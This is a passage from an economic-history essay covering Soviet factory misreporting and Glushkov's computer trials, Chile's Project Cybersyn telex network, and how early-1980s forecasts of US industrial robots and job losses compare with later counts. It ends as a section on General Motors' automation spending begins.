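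Soviet directors had good reasons to do this. A factory that beat its target could expect a higher one next year, and hidden stock protected it against suppliers who failed to deliver. The targets themselves were often bad. Cosmonaut, a magazine sympathetic to planning, points out that making a product heavier could count as a success. The government responded in 1965 by judging enterprises on sales and profitability. Cosmonaut's writer thinks OGAS would have been a better choice, since computers could have improved the planning without bringing in markets.

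Electronic payments would have left a record of each delivery with both buyer and seller, which would have made crude lies harder to tell. But the two records would still have matched if both parties had a reason to lie. In the 1970s and early 1980s, officials in Uzbekistan reported millions of tonnes of cotton that nobody had grown, and the fraud lasted because people at the receiving end took bribes to sign for the nonexistent cotton.

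Glushkov's most successful trials avoided the problem because the data came from instruments. *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, recorded in January 1982, describes how he connected sensors at several plants by telegraph to a computer in Kiev, which advised the operators. He had the best operators run production for three days, then ordinary operators with the computer's advice for another three. The ordinary operators did better at every plant, raising output by 4 percent in soda production and 10 to 12 percent in metallurgy, and the directors asked for more. These were his own trials and very short, but the gains are believable. The directors had nothing to fear from a carbon reading, and the operators stayed in control. Glushkov had not even proposed automatic control, since no director would take responsibility if steel solidified in a converter.

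In a report declassified in 2012, the CIA expected Soviet managers to resist integrated factory computer systems because these left "little room for error or obfuscation". It added that senior managers might fear losing control to the systems, while junior managers feared tighter control from above.

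## Project Cybersyn in Chile, 1971 to 1973

The Politburo had postponed a national computer network for the economy in 1970. Within two years, Chile's government had a small version running, which collected daily figures from state-owned factories and fed them to a single computer. Project Cybersyn lasted from November 1971 until the military coup of September 1973. Stafford Beer, the British consultant who led the design, had once given a paper called "The Irrelevance of Automation" at an automation conference. Cybersyn's designers promised much less than the planners of OGAS. They did not promise a life without work, but wanted the government to learn of trouble in a nationalised factory within a day or two instead of months later, and workers to share in running the factories.

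Cybersyn's admirers often cite it as evidence that computers could run an economy, though it was not a forecast of automated abundance. Most of what historians know about it comes from Eden Medina's doctoral thesis, *The State Machine* (2005), for which she read Beer's papers and interviewed the people who built the system.

### A state with too many factories

Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president in November 1970 and set out to nationalise Chile's main industries by legal means. By the end of 1971 the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. The takeovers soon went beyond the government's plan because workers were occupying factories and demanding that the state take them. Fewer than a quarter of the firms taken over in the first year had been on the government's list for nationalisation.

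The government sent managers called interventors to run these firms. It divided the posts equally among the parties in Allende's coalition, regardless of the talent available in each party. In some factories, the workers refused to listen to a manager from a rival party.

Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held the third-highest post in CORFO, the state agency in charge of nationalisation. As a student he had worked for the Chilean branch of Beer's consulting firm, and he had read Beer's books on management. In July 1971 he wrote to Beer for advice on applying them to a whole country. Beer answered that he would give up any of his existing contracts for the chance. He arrived that November, charged $500 a day, and made eleven visits of about two weeks each.

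On 12 November Beer explained his plan to Allende, who said the system must be "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". We can therefore judge Cybersyn by the government's own standard.

### Beer's model of an organisation

Beer worked in cybernetics, the science that Kitov had discovered in a Soviet military library. He based his theory of organisations on the human nervous system. The body keeps its temperature and heartbeat steady without conscious attention, and the brain takes notice mainly when something hurts. Beer thought a well-run firm should work in the same way, and he called his design the viable system model, "viable" meaning able to survive by adapting. It has five levels, which in a state enterprise would be:

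1. The plants, which do the work and produce figures about it.
2. A channel that carries those figures between the plants and up to the managers.
3. A director of operations, who handles day-to-day running.
4. A planning group, which looks ahead. Most Chilean enterprises had nothing of the kind.
5. A chief executive, who sets the overall direction.

Each enterprise sat inside an industry, each industry inside CORFO, and CORFO inside the nation. Beer thought each of them needed the same five levels.

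Beer based his argument for leaving factories alone on the British cybernetician Ross Ashby's principle that a controller needs at least as many responses as there are situations to deal with. If 100 factories can each be in one of ten conditions, there are 10^100 possible combinations, and no ministry can have a response ready for each. The factories must therefore deal with most problems themselves, and the ministry should hear only about the exceptions. Allende wanted decentralisation for political reasons, whereas Beer thought it was a practical necessity.

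The balance between factory freedom and central control depended on one number, the recovery time. When something went wrong, a factory would have a fixed period to fix it before anyone higher up heard about it. If the period was too short, officials would interfere in everything, and if it was too long, a broken boiler in one plant could stop three others. Beer called the choice of this period "designing freedom". But engineers from state agencies would choose it, and Beer accepted that people at the top of the system had to settle any conflict between a factory's freedom and the good of the whole. His model made the trade-off explicit but did not determine how much freedom a factory should get.

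### The four parts

The team could use only one of the state's four mainframe computers, so it could not build a network of computers like the one Glushkov had designed. Instead, Beer proposed linking many cheap message machines to that single computer. The project had four parts.

The first was Cybernet, a network of telex machines, which look like typewriters and send messages over telephone lines or radio links. A previous government had bought 400 of them and left them in storage, as Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn*, an excerpt from her later book. The find mattered because Chile was short of foreign currency and the United States was restricting its credit. The project's translator, Roberto Cañete, sometimes won over reluctant factory managers by promising free telex installation.

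Cyberstride was the software that looked for unusual production figures. Consultants from Arthur Andersen in London wrote a temporary version, and Chilean engineers under Isaquino Benadof worked on a permanent one.

CHECO, short for "Chilean economy", was a computer simulator that officials could use to try out a policy before adopting it. Ron Anderton, a systems engineer, led most of the work from England.

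People remember Cybersyn for its operations room, a six-sided room with seven orange and cream chairs facing inward and screens on the walls. Each chair had an ashtray and a place for a drink, but the room had no table, because Beer thought that paper got in the way of conversation. People controlled the screens with large buttons in the armrests, because Beer assumed that the men in the chairs could not type and wanted to remove "the girl between themselves and the machinery". He also said that the buttons would suit workers' committees.

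### A cotton mill's daily figure

The Yarur mill, Chile's largest textile factory, was one of the first that the engineers connected to the system. To see how the system handled a figure, suppose that the mill weaves 84,000 metres of cloth on Monday (all quantities here are invented). Engineers have already visited the mill, drawn a flow chart of its work and chosen about five figures to track, such as cloth woven, cotton used, energy used and the share of workers absent, which the team treated as a sign of "social unease". They have estimated that the mill could weave 105,000 metres a day with its present looms, staff and supplies, and 140,000 if the state invested to remove its bottlenecks.

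1. Someone at the mill types the figure into a telex machine, and a machine at CORFO's headquarters in Santiago prints it.
2. A worker from ECOM, the state computer agency, copies the printed number onto a punched card by hand and feeds the card into the mainframe.
3. Cyberstride converts the number into three ratios. Productivity is actual output divided by what the mill could do now, 84/105 = 0.80. Latency is what it could do now divided by what it could do after investment, 105/140 = 0.75. Performance is the product of the two, 0.60.
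4. The program compares the ratios with the mill's normal range and recent history. If they look ordinary, it discards them.
5. If they do not, it issues a warning, which Beer called an algedonic signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. The mill's manager receives the warning first.
6. If the trouble outlasts the recovery time, CORFO's textile committee hears of it, then CORFO's general management, and finally the officials in the operations room.

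The ratios have no units, so an official who knew nothing about weaving could compare the mill with a cement works.

In the fourth step, Cyberstride used a method that the statisticians P. J. Harrison and C. F. Stevens had published in 1971, which treats each new figure as evidence for or against several explanations. Suppose the mill's daily productivity is usually within about 0.03 of 0.80, but on Tuesday it falls to 0.65. Ordinary variation cannot plausibly explain that drop, but a one-day accident or a lasting fault, such as a worn-out engine, could. If six in ten such drops have been accidents in the past, the program gives an accident a 60 percent chance and a lasting fault 40 percent.

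On Wednesday the figure is 0.66. If Tuesday's drop had been an accident, productivity should have returned to around 0.80, and a second low figure would be almost impossible. The program therefore raises the chance of a lasting fault from 40 percent to nearly 100. If Wednesday's figure had been 0.79, the program would have put the chance of an accident at nearly 100 percent and taken no action.

The method therefore needs a second day's figure for certainty, and it depends on figures arriving promptly. Each enterprise could report only once a day, although Beer's early reports described a tool for "real-time" control. Benadof told Medina that reminding managers to send their figures was a great frustration. On the first mainframe the team used, an IBM, results could take more than 48 hours. With a two-day wait, Wednesday's figure would produce its warning on Friday, when the mill's manager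 would have known about the engine for three days. Moving to a less busy Burroughs machine helped, but the clerks still had to copy every number by hand.

Beer intended the fifth step to protect the factory's freedom, but it did not work that way. In Medina's article *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006), Benadof recalls that his office sent the results to CORFO's telex room without telling the factories' managers. According to Medina's book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), staff alerted the factory, the telex room and the project director, Raúl Espejo, at the same time. In both accounts, the manager lost the head start that was supposed to keep officials out.

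### How far each part got

The team's schedule, which Beer titled "Programme Beat-the-Clock", set October 1972 as the finish date for the whole system. The parts progressed at very different speeds.

| Part | Plan | What the team achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | Telex links to every nationalised firm | Working from March 1972, in regular use until the coup |
| Cyberstride | 30 enterprises connected by August 1972 | First printout on 21 March 1972; 26.7 percent of enterprises connected to some degree by May 1973 |
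| CHECO | A simulator for testing policies | A tentative model by September 1972, which never left the experimental stage |
| Operations room | Ready by November 1972 | A prototype in late December 1972, with very limited functions |

The 26.7 percent figure is the government's own count, from Allende's message to Congress in May 1973, and "to some degree" could mean anything from a full set of daily figures to a telex machine and a half-finished flow chart. The figure covers more than 100 enterprises, which brought in half of the nationalised sector's revenue. On average they earned nearly three times as much as the enterprises not yet included, so the engineers had sensibly begun with the big ones.

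Cybersyn reached that many firms quickly, in eighteen months with one shared computer, but its task was small compared with Soviet ambitions. Medina estimates that all 420 firms in the state and mixed sectors would have supplied just under 3,000 figures, whereas Soviet planners had faced about 50 million variables. Cybersyn could manage with so few because it monitored output and raised alarms, leaving people to decide how to respond, instead of calculating a plan.

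CHECO gave poor results when the team tested it on national statistics, and Beer and his colleagues blamed the delay in gathering the data. Beer later wrote that "no-one was anxious to place reliance on the results". The first time Allende sat in one of the operations room's chairs and pressed a button, the electrical system shorted out.

### The truckers' strike of October 1972

The strike began among owners of small trucking businesses in Aisén, a remote southern province. Their association, which had 40,000 members, opposed a plan for a rival state trucking company. Shopkeepers, bank clerks, professional associations and some students and peasants joined, and the strike lasted nearly four weeks. *Chile: the balanced view*, a collection of articles on the period, notes that Allende's supporters called it an employers' lockout and his opponents called it a national strike.

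Trucks carried much of Chile's food, fuel and raw materials, so the government had to keep some goods moving with the vehicles it still controlled. Flores set up an emergency centre at CORFO with 20 telex machines. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Officials across the country reported which roads the strikers had blocked, where trucks were standing and which plants were running out of supplies. The centre replied with instructions on where to send fuel, materials and vehicles.

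Gustavo Silva, CORFO's energy secretary at the time, told Medina in 2003 that the network had coordinated about 200 trucks loyal to the government against 40,000 striking drivers. Two hundred trucks could not replace a national trucking industry, however well they were directed, so much of the country must have kept going on stocks, railways, army transport and drivers who ignored the strike. The telex could still have helped the government decide which few loads mattered most.

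In Medina's account, most of the people who praise the network had built it or gained from it. Flores became economics minister shortly afterwards, and he thought the telex was part of the reason. His colleague Herman Schwember wrote to Beer that their influence had "exceeded our best imagination". These witnesses saw the events first-hand, but they were poor judges of what would have happened without the network.

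The strike ended with a political settlement in which Allende brought three senior military officers into his cabinet. The government survived but lost some of its independence.

After the strike, CORFO staff used the telex to compile a daily report on production, transport and shortages for the presidential palace. Its figures were several days old, but the official statistics it supplemented had taken six months to collect, so this was a lasting improvement. When truck owners struck again in August 1973, the government used the network the same way, but it could not prevent attacks on the trucks, buses and trains that kept running. Twenty people had died by mid-August.

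### Admirers and a sceptic

Phillips (2013), in *Cybersyn and Allende's socialist internet*, calls the project an experiment in "non-centralised economic planning" that the coup cut short. ZNetwork, a left-wing website, describes a plan in which every factory would send in data, elected officials would calculate what the country needed, and instructions would go back in real time. Some people hoped for such a system, but Chile's government never had one.

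Blopig's *Project Cybersyn*, a blog post, goes further and credits the project with part of the growth in Allende's first year in office, when national output rose by nearly 8 percent. But Beer arrived in Santiago on the government's first anniversary, after that growth had happened. It came mainly from higher wages and government spending, which brought idle factories back into use.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi's *Project Cybersyn* (2022), a set of notes based on Medina's book and the project's technical papers, is the most useful corrective to these accounts. He concludes that only the telex network proved useful, and not for its intended purpose. During the strike, the staff did not use Cyberstride or the operations room, and the telex network's main advantage over the telephone was that it left a written record. He thinks telegrams would have worked as well. The operations room's screens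 showed slides and were not connected to a computer, and graphic designers had drawn every chart by hand.

Shalizi also rejects the idea that Cybersyn planned anything or could have replaced markets. If the system flagged a cotton shortage at a mill, a manager or official still had to find more cotton. He thinks a finished version would have been an early "dashboard", a display of indicators that warns when one of them changes, and he does not consider that a small achievement.

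This assessment seems right about the parts, but it perhaps undervalues the telex a little. A government that needs to send 2,000 messages a day benefits from a line that many offices can use at once and that prints each message where everyone in the room can see it. Shalizi himself grants that the network probably gave the government more time and a better bargaining position.

Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) calls the project "a masterful branding effort", and some of Beer's actions support this. He asked the folk singer Ángel Parra to write a song about the computer for factory floors, and he urged the government to feature Cybersyn in its propaganda. But the telex network was a mundane tool that worked every day and had nothing to do with branding.

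### An estimate from 2026

In *Networked Information and Industrial Output* (2026), the economist Sebastian Edwards tries to measure what the system did during the strike, using monthly output figures for twenty sectors of Chilean industry. Total output fell by roughly 9 percent, but the strike was bound to hurt some sectors more than others, so a simple comparison would not show whether the government had protected any of them.

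Edwards therefore built a model of how the loss of trucks should have affected each sector. It combines two standard ways of describing production. In one, a factory needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so a bakery with half its flour makes half its bread. In the other, a factory can partly replace one input with another. The model predicts each sector's output during the strike, and Edwards uses the difference between actual and predicted output to measure how well the sector held up.

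The four sectors the government had named as priorities scored an average of 17 points higher on the output index than predicted, a large difference compared with the national fall of about 9 percent.

Edwards used a permutation test to check whether luck could explain the priority sectors' advantage over the others. There are 4,845 ways to choose four sectors out of twenty, and about one in ten would produce a gap at least as large as the gap for the government's four (p = 0.100). Economists usually want one in twenty or fewer before they call a result statistically significant. The result makes some protection more likely than not, but chance remains a reasonable explanation.

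The differences between sectors are more informative than the average. The sectors that held up had state-owned firms, simple supply chains and military help with distribution. In food and beverages, where coordination was hardest and mattered most, priority status made no measurable difference. Edwards calls the result "a partial vindication" and writes that the system worked best for the sectors that were easiest to protect.

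Even that may give Cybersyn too much credit. Priority sectors got soldiers and official attention as well as telex messages, and the comparison cannot easily separate their effects, so the four sectors might have done as well with soldiers and telephones. The estimate would also be too high if the model overstated how badly a truck shortage would hurt the priority sectors, because they would then have beaten its predictions without any help. Since the staff did not use Cyberstride or the operations room during the strike, Edwards's result is relevant to emergency coordination by telex but provides little evidence about Beer's self-regulating factories.

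### Problems before the coup

The larger claims for Cybersyn were that it would catch trouble before it became serious, preserve factories' autonomy and give workers a share in running them. Testing the first claim would have required a year or two of ordinary business, in which someone could compare connected enterprises with similar ones outside the system and count how often managers learned something new from a warning. Chile had no such period, since real wages fell 9 percent in 1972 and prices rose 183 percent between March 1972 and March 1973. The connected enterprises were also much larger than the others, which would have made any comparison difficult.

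Beer made one dated forecast. In October 1972, the month of the strike, he wrote that the target was "to make Chilean industry fully effective in one year". The coup came a month before the deadline, and "fully effective" has no agreed measure. But in August 1973 the country was in the middle of a second truckers' strike, and its industry was not fully effective by any reasonable definition. The forecast had failed by then, mostly for reasons that Cybersyn could not have influenced.

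The factory models tracked materials and output, but the government's worst problems were inflation, hoarding, the black market, the shortage of foreign credit and political violence. Flores turned to other work because, as he told Medina, he had known the room was "not going to stop tanks and planes". Beer instead proposed Cyberfolk, a set of meters that people at home could use to show the government how pleased they were with a politician's televised speech. He saw the meters as a way for officials to respond to the public rather than repress it, but the team built only a handful of prototypes.

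Worker participation had largely failed before the coup. The engineers had instructions to work with committees of workers when they modelled a factory, but they often talked down to the workers or dealt only with managers. Most workers never learned that the system existed. Tomás Kohn, who modelled the textile mills, wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he had not met a single manager who was really motivated by the central idea. He wrote that managers accepted the tools if they made traditional management more effective. Thirty years later Vicente Poblete, who had run the Yarur mill for the state, could not remember the computer system. His memory is weak evidence, because he was old and had spent 744 days in a prison camp after the coup, but it is consistent with Kohn's letter.

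At MADEMSA, an electrical appliance maker, employees used the system's figures to work out bonuses. Raimundo Beca, a manager there who also ran the state computer agency, said this encouraged them. The factory dropped the system when he left.

Workers did gain some influence in these years by means that did not involve computers. In 1971 the government and the national union federation agreed on a system of elected production committees, with five workers and six government appointees on each enterprise's governing council. By June 1972 some version of this system existed in 76 percent of public enterprises.

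Critics in Chile and abroad feared that the system would concentrate power. A Chilean news magazine ran an article about "Mr. Beer's Big Brother", and the British magazine *New Scientist* also faulted the system for centralisation. Beer thought this unfair, but in 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems, and he worried that his tools could become "instruments of oppression" if someone used them without the rest of his design. His worry was justified, because the police could look for strikes using the same daily absence figures that a manager could use to spot bad conditions in a factory.

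We also do not know whether managers would have reported honestly, a question that Shalizi points out Medina does not discuss. Cybersyn's figures seldom led to decisions about a particular factory, so managers had little reason to lie, and they often did not report at all. If officials had begun to use the figures to allocate cotton or money, managers would have had the same reasons as Soviet directors to misstate them.

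On 8 September 1973 Allende asked the team to move the operations room into the presidential palace. Medina does not know why, and Shalizi suspects that Allende wanted to be closer to the centre of the telex network. Three days later the armed forces bombed the palace, and Allende died there. Members of the team fled CORFO's headquarters with project documents. Officers tried several times to understand how the system worked, then gave up and dismantled the room.

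## Forecasts of industrial robots for 1990

Project Cybersyn ended before anyone could test it in ordinary years. About a decade later, several American forecasters predicted how many robots would be at work in US factories in 1990, so we can check their claims exactly.

The trade defined an industrial robot as a mechanical arm that moved parts or tools through a programmed series of motions and could be reprogrammed for another job. Unimation, an American company, installed the first commercial one in the car industry in 1961 and had sold only 200 by 1970. The robots of 1982 mostly welded, painted and loaded other machines. Few could see or feel, so most failed if a part arrived crooked. Even so, within about a year *Time*, *Newsweek*, *Fortune* and *Business Week* had run cover stories or special reports on them, during the worst recession since the 1930s.

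### Six forecasts and one count

In *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, Hunt and Hunt (1983), of the W. E. Upjohn Institute, an employment research body, collected the forecasts that the industry took seriously and added their own. They estimated that about 7,000 robots were operating in the United States at the end of 1982. In September 1991 there were 37,000, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race*.

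| Forecaster | Robots forecast for 1990 | Multiple of 37,000 | Yearly growth needed from 7,000 at end of 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 | 1.4–2.7 | 28–39% |
| Robot Institute of America | 75,000–100,000 | 2.0–2.7 | 35–39% |
| Paul Aron, Daiwa Securities | about 95,000 | 2.6 | 39% |
| Laura Conigliaro, Prudential-Bache | 122,000 | 3.3 | 43% |
| Delphi panel | 150,000 | 4.1 | 47% |
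| Joseph Engelberger, Unimation | 150,000 | 4.1 | 47% |
| Reported in 1991 | 37,000 | 1.0 | 23% |

(Hunt and Hunt calculated some of these totals from the forecasters' sales figures. A Delphi panel is a group of experts who answer the same questions over several rounds until their answers converge.)

Every forecast was too high, including the most cautious. Hunt and Hunt gave a low and a high case, each with stated assumptions about interest rates and economic growth. They called 50,000 robots a minimum, but the actual number was well below that.

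The published forecasts for the 1980s assumed growth of 35 to 45 percent a year. Actual growth was 23 to 26 percent, depending on which early count is used as the starting point. The lowest forecast needed growth only about five percentage points a year higher than that, but the difference compounded over eight years and left the forecast 35 percent too high. Hunt and Hunt calculated that 6,800 robots would become about 55,000 by 1990 at 30 percent annual growth and 100,000 at 40 percent, and gave this sensitivity as their reason for publishing a range.

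American factories reached 50,000 robots about four years later than forecast. WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995) gives the trade association's estimate as 53,000. The sales forecasts were further off. Forecasters expected American firms to buy between 21,575 and 40,000 robots in 1990. According to *UN World Robot Statistics 1999*, they bought 10,900 in 1998, about half the lowest forecast for 1990.

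### A better forecast on the same pages

In *The Impacts of Industrial Robots*, Ayres and Miller (1981) described a "virtual population explosion" in robots, from 200 in 1970 to 4,000 in 1980. That is 35 percent a year, the same rate that Engelberger expected for the industry in the 1980s. But growth from 200 robots is weak evidence about growth from 4,000. A few car makers buying welding robots can multiply a stock of 200 by twenty, but the industry has to find new kinds of customer to do it again.

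Hunt and Hunt used a better guide, the growth of two earlier technologies that firms had bought to change how they worked. The number of digital computers in the United States grew about 25 percent a year from 1961 to 1979, starting when annual sales were roughly the same as those of robots in 1982. Numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions, grew about 15 percent a year from 1965 to 1981, far more slowly than people had predicted.

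If we apply the growth rates of these two cases to 7,000 robots for eight years, we get a range of 21,000 to 42,000. The actual figure was 37,000. Two cases are a small reference class, and Hunt and Hunt warned that such analogies prove nothing. They used the comparison only to argue against wilder forecasts, and built their own by adding up what each industry might install for each type of task. For cars they relied heavily on the manufacturers' announced plans, which totaled nearly 20,000 robots by 1990, so their forecast included some of the car makers' optimism.

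The forecast also depended on robots becoming able to do assembly work. Hunt and Hunt expected between 9,200 and 23,800 assembly robots by 1990. At the end of 1982, only 73 of the 6,301 robots in one American count did assembly. An assembly robot had to put together perhaps 8 to 16 parts perfectly for 14 hours a day, usually with no way to detect whether it was holding the right part.

### Jobs lost and jobs created

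The forecasts of both job losses and job gains were much less accurate. The policy analyst Pat Choate warned that 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers, and a similar number in services, would probably lose their existing jobs, many of them in the mid to late 1980s. Marvin Cetron, a professional forecaster, and the journalist Thomas O'Toole expected as many as 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990. *Newsweek* printed an estimate that 800,000 people would be making robots. The secretary of labour, Raymond Donovan, said that half the workers in any factory might be engineers, technicians and other white-collar staff by then.

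Hunt and Hunt tested these claims by comparing them with the expected number of robots. Nobody in the industry expected more than 150,000, so 1.5 million technicians would have meant at least ten for every robot. With the 37,000 robots that American factories actually had, there would have been about forty technicians for each. An industry with 800,000 workers would have been bigger than the American car industry of the time.

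According to the *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*, a report from the Commerce Department's export bureau (BXA), the surviving American robot companies employed 1,440 people in 1985 and 1,345 in 1989. That count leaves out firms that had quit the business, but even if the true figure was ten times as high, *Newsweek*'s estimate was about sixty times too large.

Choate's forecast is harder to judge. He combined jobs lost to robots with jobs lost to foreign production and did not say how many were due to robots. Steady total employment does not refute him, since he was forecasting displacement. But his number was too high on any reading. Factories employed about 17.4 million people in 1982 and about 17.7 million in 1990, and he was forecasting that more than half of the 1982 workers would lose their jobs. A National Academy of Sciences panel reported in its 1987 *Findings*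 that a little over a million experienced workers a year had permanently lost jobs between 1979 and 1983, across the whole economy and from all causes. Eight years at that rate comes to roughly 8 or 9 million people, compared with Choate's 20 to 30 million. The panel thought imports, the strong dollar and slow growth abroad had caused more of the job losses than new technology.

Hunt and Hunt estimated that robots would eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs by 1990, or about two for each robot. At that ratio, 37,000 robots would have eliminated about 70,000 jobs, though nobody measured the true number. For comparison, Hunt and Hunt calculated that ordinary productivity growth of 2.1 percent a year would have removed 4.6 million manufacturing jobs by 1990 if factory output had stayed fixed from 1978. Their highest estimate for robots was about 4 percent of that. On that assumption, ordinary productivity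 growth threatened far more jobs than robots did, but output does not stay fixed.

They did expect harm to be concentrated in certain jobs and places. In car plants, robots would take over 15 to 20 percent of welding jobs and 27 to 37 percent of painting jobs. Michigan, with more than a third of the car industry's production workers, would be hit harder than other states. They thought normal turnover would spare most existing workers from layoffs, but that young people looking for a first factory job would find "more and more factory gates closed".

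Hunt and Hunt thought misreadings of research by Ayres and Miller at Carnegie Mellon University had caused some of the confusion in the press. Ayres and Miller had asked 16 companies which jobs robots could do. They concluded that robots then on sale could in theory replace about 1 million of 8 million factory operators, and that robots with simple senses could replace 3 million, but that this would take at least twenty years. They also thought it conceivable that robots would replace almost all factory operators by 2025.

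### What a robot cost besides the robot

Robots needed a great deal of investment in addition to the robots themselves. In a 1982 study of robots in the car industry for the US Department of Transportation, William Tanner and William Adolfson broke down the cost of two typical installations. The figures here are in thousands of dollars, with some of their categories combined.

| Item | One robot loading a machine | Twelve robots welding car bodies |
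|---|---|---|
| Robots | 55 (44%) | 850 (34%) |
| System design | 10 | 250 |
| Tools, conveyors and fixtures | 20 | 550 |
| Controls and safety equipment | 12 | 250 |
| Site preparation and moving equipment | 10 | 150 |
| Assembly, installation, programming and testing | 5 | 350 |
| Training | 3 | 25 |
| Lost production during start-up | 10 | 75 |
| Total | 125 | 2,500 |

Falling robot prices encouraged forecasters, but halving the price would have cut the cost of the first installation by only 22 percent and of the second by 17 percent. The other costs were mostly for engineering work specific to each factory, which mass production of robots does not make cheaper.

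Suppose the single robot replaces one worker on each of two shifts, and each worker costs the firm $25,000 a year (an invented figure). Leaving out maintenance and interest, the robot alone pays for itself in 13 months, but the whole installation takes two and a half years. The Delphi panel reported that American firms wanted their money back in two to three years, so this project just passes. A six-month delay in getting the robot to work would extend the payback to the three-year limit, and robot users told Hunt and Hunt to expect such delays. If the factory runs only one shift, the payback takes five years and the firm doesn't buy the robot.

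Other estimates of the robot's share differ. The Office of Technology Assessment (1984), which did research for Congress, put it at 56 percent on average in *Programmable Automation Industries*, though an industry participant it quoted thought the basic mechanism was only a quarter of a system. The office also reported that some buyers had given up on their robots, which it had not seen with computer-aided design. Firms lacked people who could make the machines work. When one company advertised for an engineer with robotics experience, only one applicant showed any, and it was slight.

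Labour was also easier to find in the United States than in the countries that adopted robots fastest. According to BXA, Japan, Sweden and West Germany had used early robots to make up for labour shortages, while American manufacturers could hire semi-skilled workers for less than a robot cost. By the American definition, Japan had 31,900 robots at the end of 1982, five times as many as the United States.

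Demand also came from too few buyers. Tech Monitor reported in 1987 that General Motors, which had planned to go from 302 robots in 1980 to 14,000 in 1990, made up 40 percent of the American market. When car makers cut their orders, sales fell from 6,748 robots in 1985 to 5,713 in 1986. Robot makers lost money in four of the five years from 1985 to 1989, and by the end of the decade imports supplied well over half the market. Robots did prove capable of welding and painting, though adoption was weak, but the forecast of a large new American industry failed even as factories bought more robots every few years.

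### Who made the forecasts

Engelberger was president of Unimation, the leading American robot maker, and his forecast tied for the highest. Conigliaro and Aron worked for securities firms whose clients wanted to know about growth industries. As many as 90 percent of the Delphi panel came from companies that used robots. A programme of industrial sponsors partly funded Ayres and Miller's research.

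Financial interest explains less of the error than one might expect. The Robot Institute of America, the industry's trade association, published one of the lower forecasts, below Conigliaro's. Hunt and Hunt had no robots to sell and were working partly for a Michigan state committee that wanted to plan training, but their forecast was still too high. They used the other forecasts as inputs, and everyone relied on the car makers' plans, so the errors had a common source. Agreement among the six forecasts is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among six independent ones would be.

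The most extreme forecasts were about jobs, and they came from people outside the industry. Robot makers complained to Hunt and Hunt about "off-the-wall" predictions in the press. They had reason to complain, because the public might have turned against them if it expected robots to take millions of jobs.

### Robots and jobs since 1990

American factories had 393,700 robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025). That is more than ten times the 1991 figure, but growth averaged only about 7 percent a year. American firms installed almost 38,500 more in 2025, which is more than the whole country had in 1990, the year the forecasts were for. The world total passed 5 million in 2025, and China accounted for 59 percent of that year's installations, according to the federation's *Five Million Robots now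 Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation, an industry body, expects worldwide installations to grow by roughly 8 percent a year until 2029, a much lower rate than forecasters predicted in the early 1980s.

Ayres and Miller's speculation about 2025 did not come true. American factories still employed more than 12 million people that year, or about thirty for every robot.

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo measured the effect of robots on employment by comparing local labour markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007. Some areas had many industries that were adopting robots, and others had few. They based their measure of adoption on the same industries in Europe, to avoid confusing the effect of robots with the troubles of particular American industries. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage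 points and wages by about 0.4 percent. That comes to roughly 400,000 jobs lost nationwide, or about three for each robot, somewhat more than Hunt and Hunt's two.

The local results are stronger evidence than the national total. A comparison between areas cannot show gains that reach everyone, such as cheaper cars, so Acemoglu and Restrepo needed a model of trade between areas to estimate the national total from the local results. Even if that total is right, it is small compared with the more than 3 million factory jobs that the United States lost between 2000 and 2007, many of them to imports.

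Results differed in other countries. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that each robot in Germany eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, but that new service jobs made up for the loss. Most workers already in the plants kept their jobs, often in new roles. The reduction came from factories hiring fewer young people, as Hunt and Hunt had feared. In Japan, Daisuke Adachi and colleagues found that falling robot prices were associated with higher employment, probably because cheaper production let firms sell more.

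## General Motors and the lights-out factory

The General Motors robot plans that forecasters had relied on grew out of a crisis. In 1980 the company lost $763 million, only the second annual loss in its 72-year history, according to Armstrong and Shah's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots*. Roger Smith, who became chairman the next year, visited a Toyota factory and decided that GM had to automate to compete. *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, a Tuck School of Business teaching case, quotes him as saying, "Automation came along just in time to save us."

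In 1984, GM announced a target of 14,000 robots by 1990, according to Weber's *GM Centennial* (2008). It had 302 in 1980, so reaching the target required average growth of 47 percent a year for a decade. The target was more than a third of the 37,000 robots that all American factories had in 1991. GM planned to install most of its robots after 1985 and to use over a third of them for assembly, which robots could not yet do well, so the plan depended on engineers solving that problem within a few years.

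Smith blamed GM's trouble mainly on wages. He told the car workers' union that each extra dollar it asked for made a thousand more robots look practical.

### What the billions paid for

Published totals for GM's programme range from about $40 billion to about $90 billion. Most of them cover all of the company's capital spending, though people often quote them as the cost of automation.

| Amount | Period | What it counts |
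|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | 1980s | A capital programme that included new assembly plants (Weber) |
| $45 billion | 1980–1986 | Everything GM spent on the car business, according to its finance chief |
| $34.7 billion | 1986–1989 | Planned capital spending, from the same finance chief |
| $25 billion | 1983–1985 | "New technology and automation" (Tuck School of Business) |

The finance chief's two figures add up to nearly $80 billion for the decade. The $90 billion total presumably covers the same spending plus overruns and a later year. Even the $25 billion looks too broad. The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reported in November 1986 that GM was spending $10 to $11 billion a year on capital improvements of every kind, yet Tuck's figure for automation alone in 1985 is $10 billion.

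The robots must have cost far less than these sums. At the 1982 rate of about $2.5 million for a twelve-robot welding line, all 14,000 planned robots would have cost about $3 billion. Most of the money went to buildings, tooling for new models and other machinery, which GM would have needed in some form even without robots.

GM's capital spending was a poor investment. F. Alan Smith, the finance chief, said in 1986 that it seemed almost inversely related to operating profit. He pointed out that GM could buy Toyota and Nissan for the $34.7 billion it was about to spend.

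### The axle plant at Saginaw

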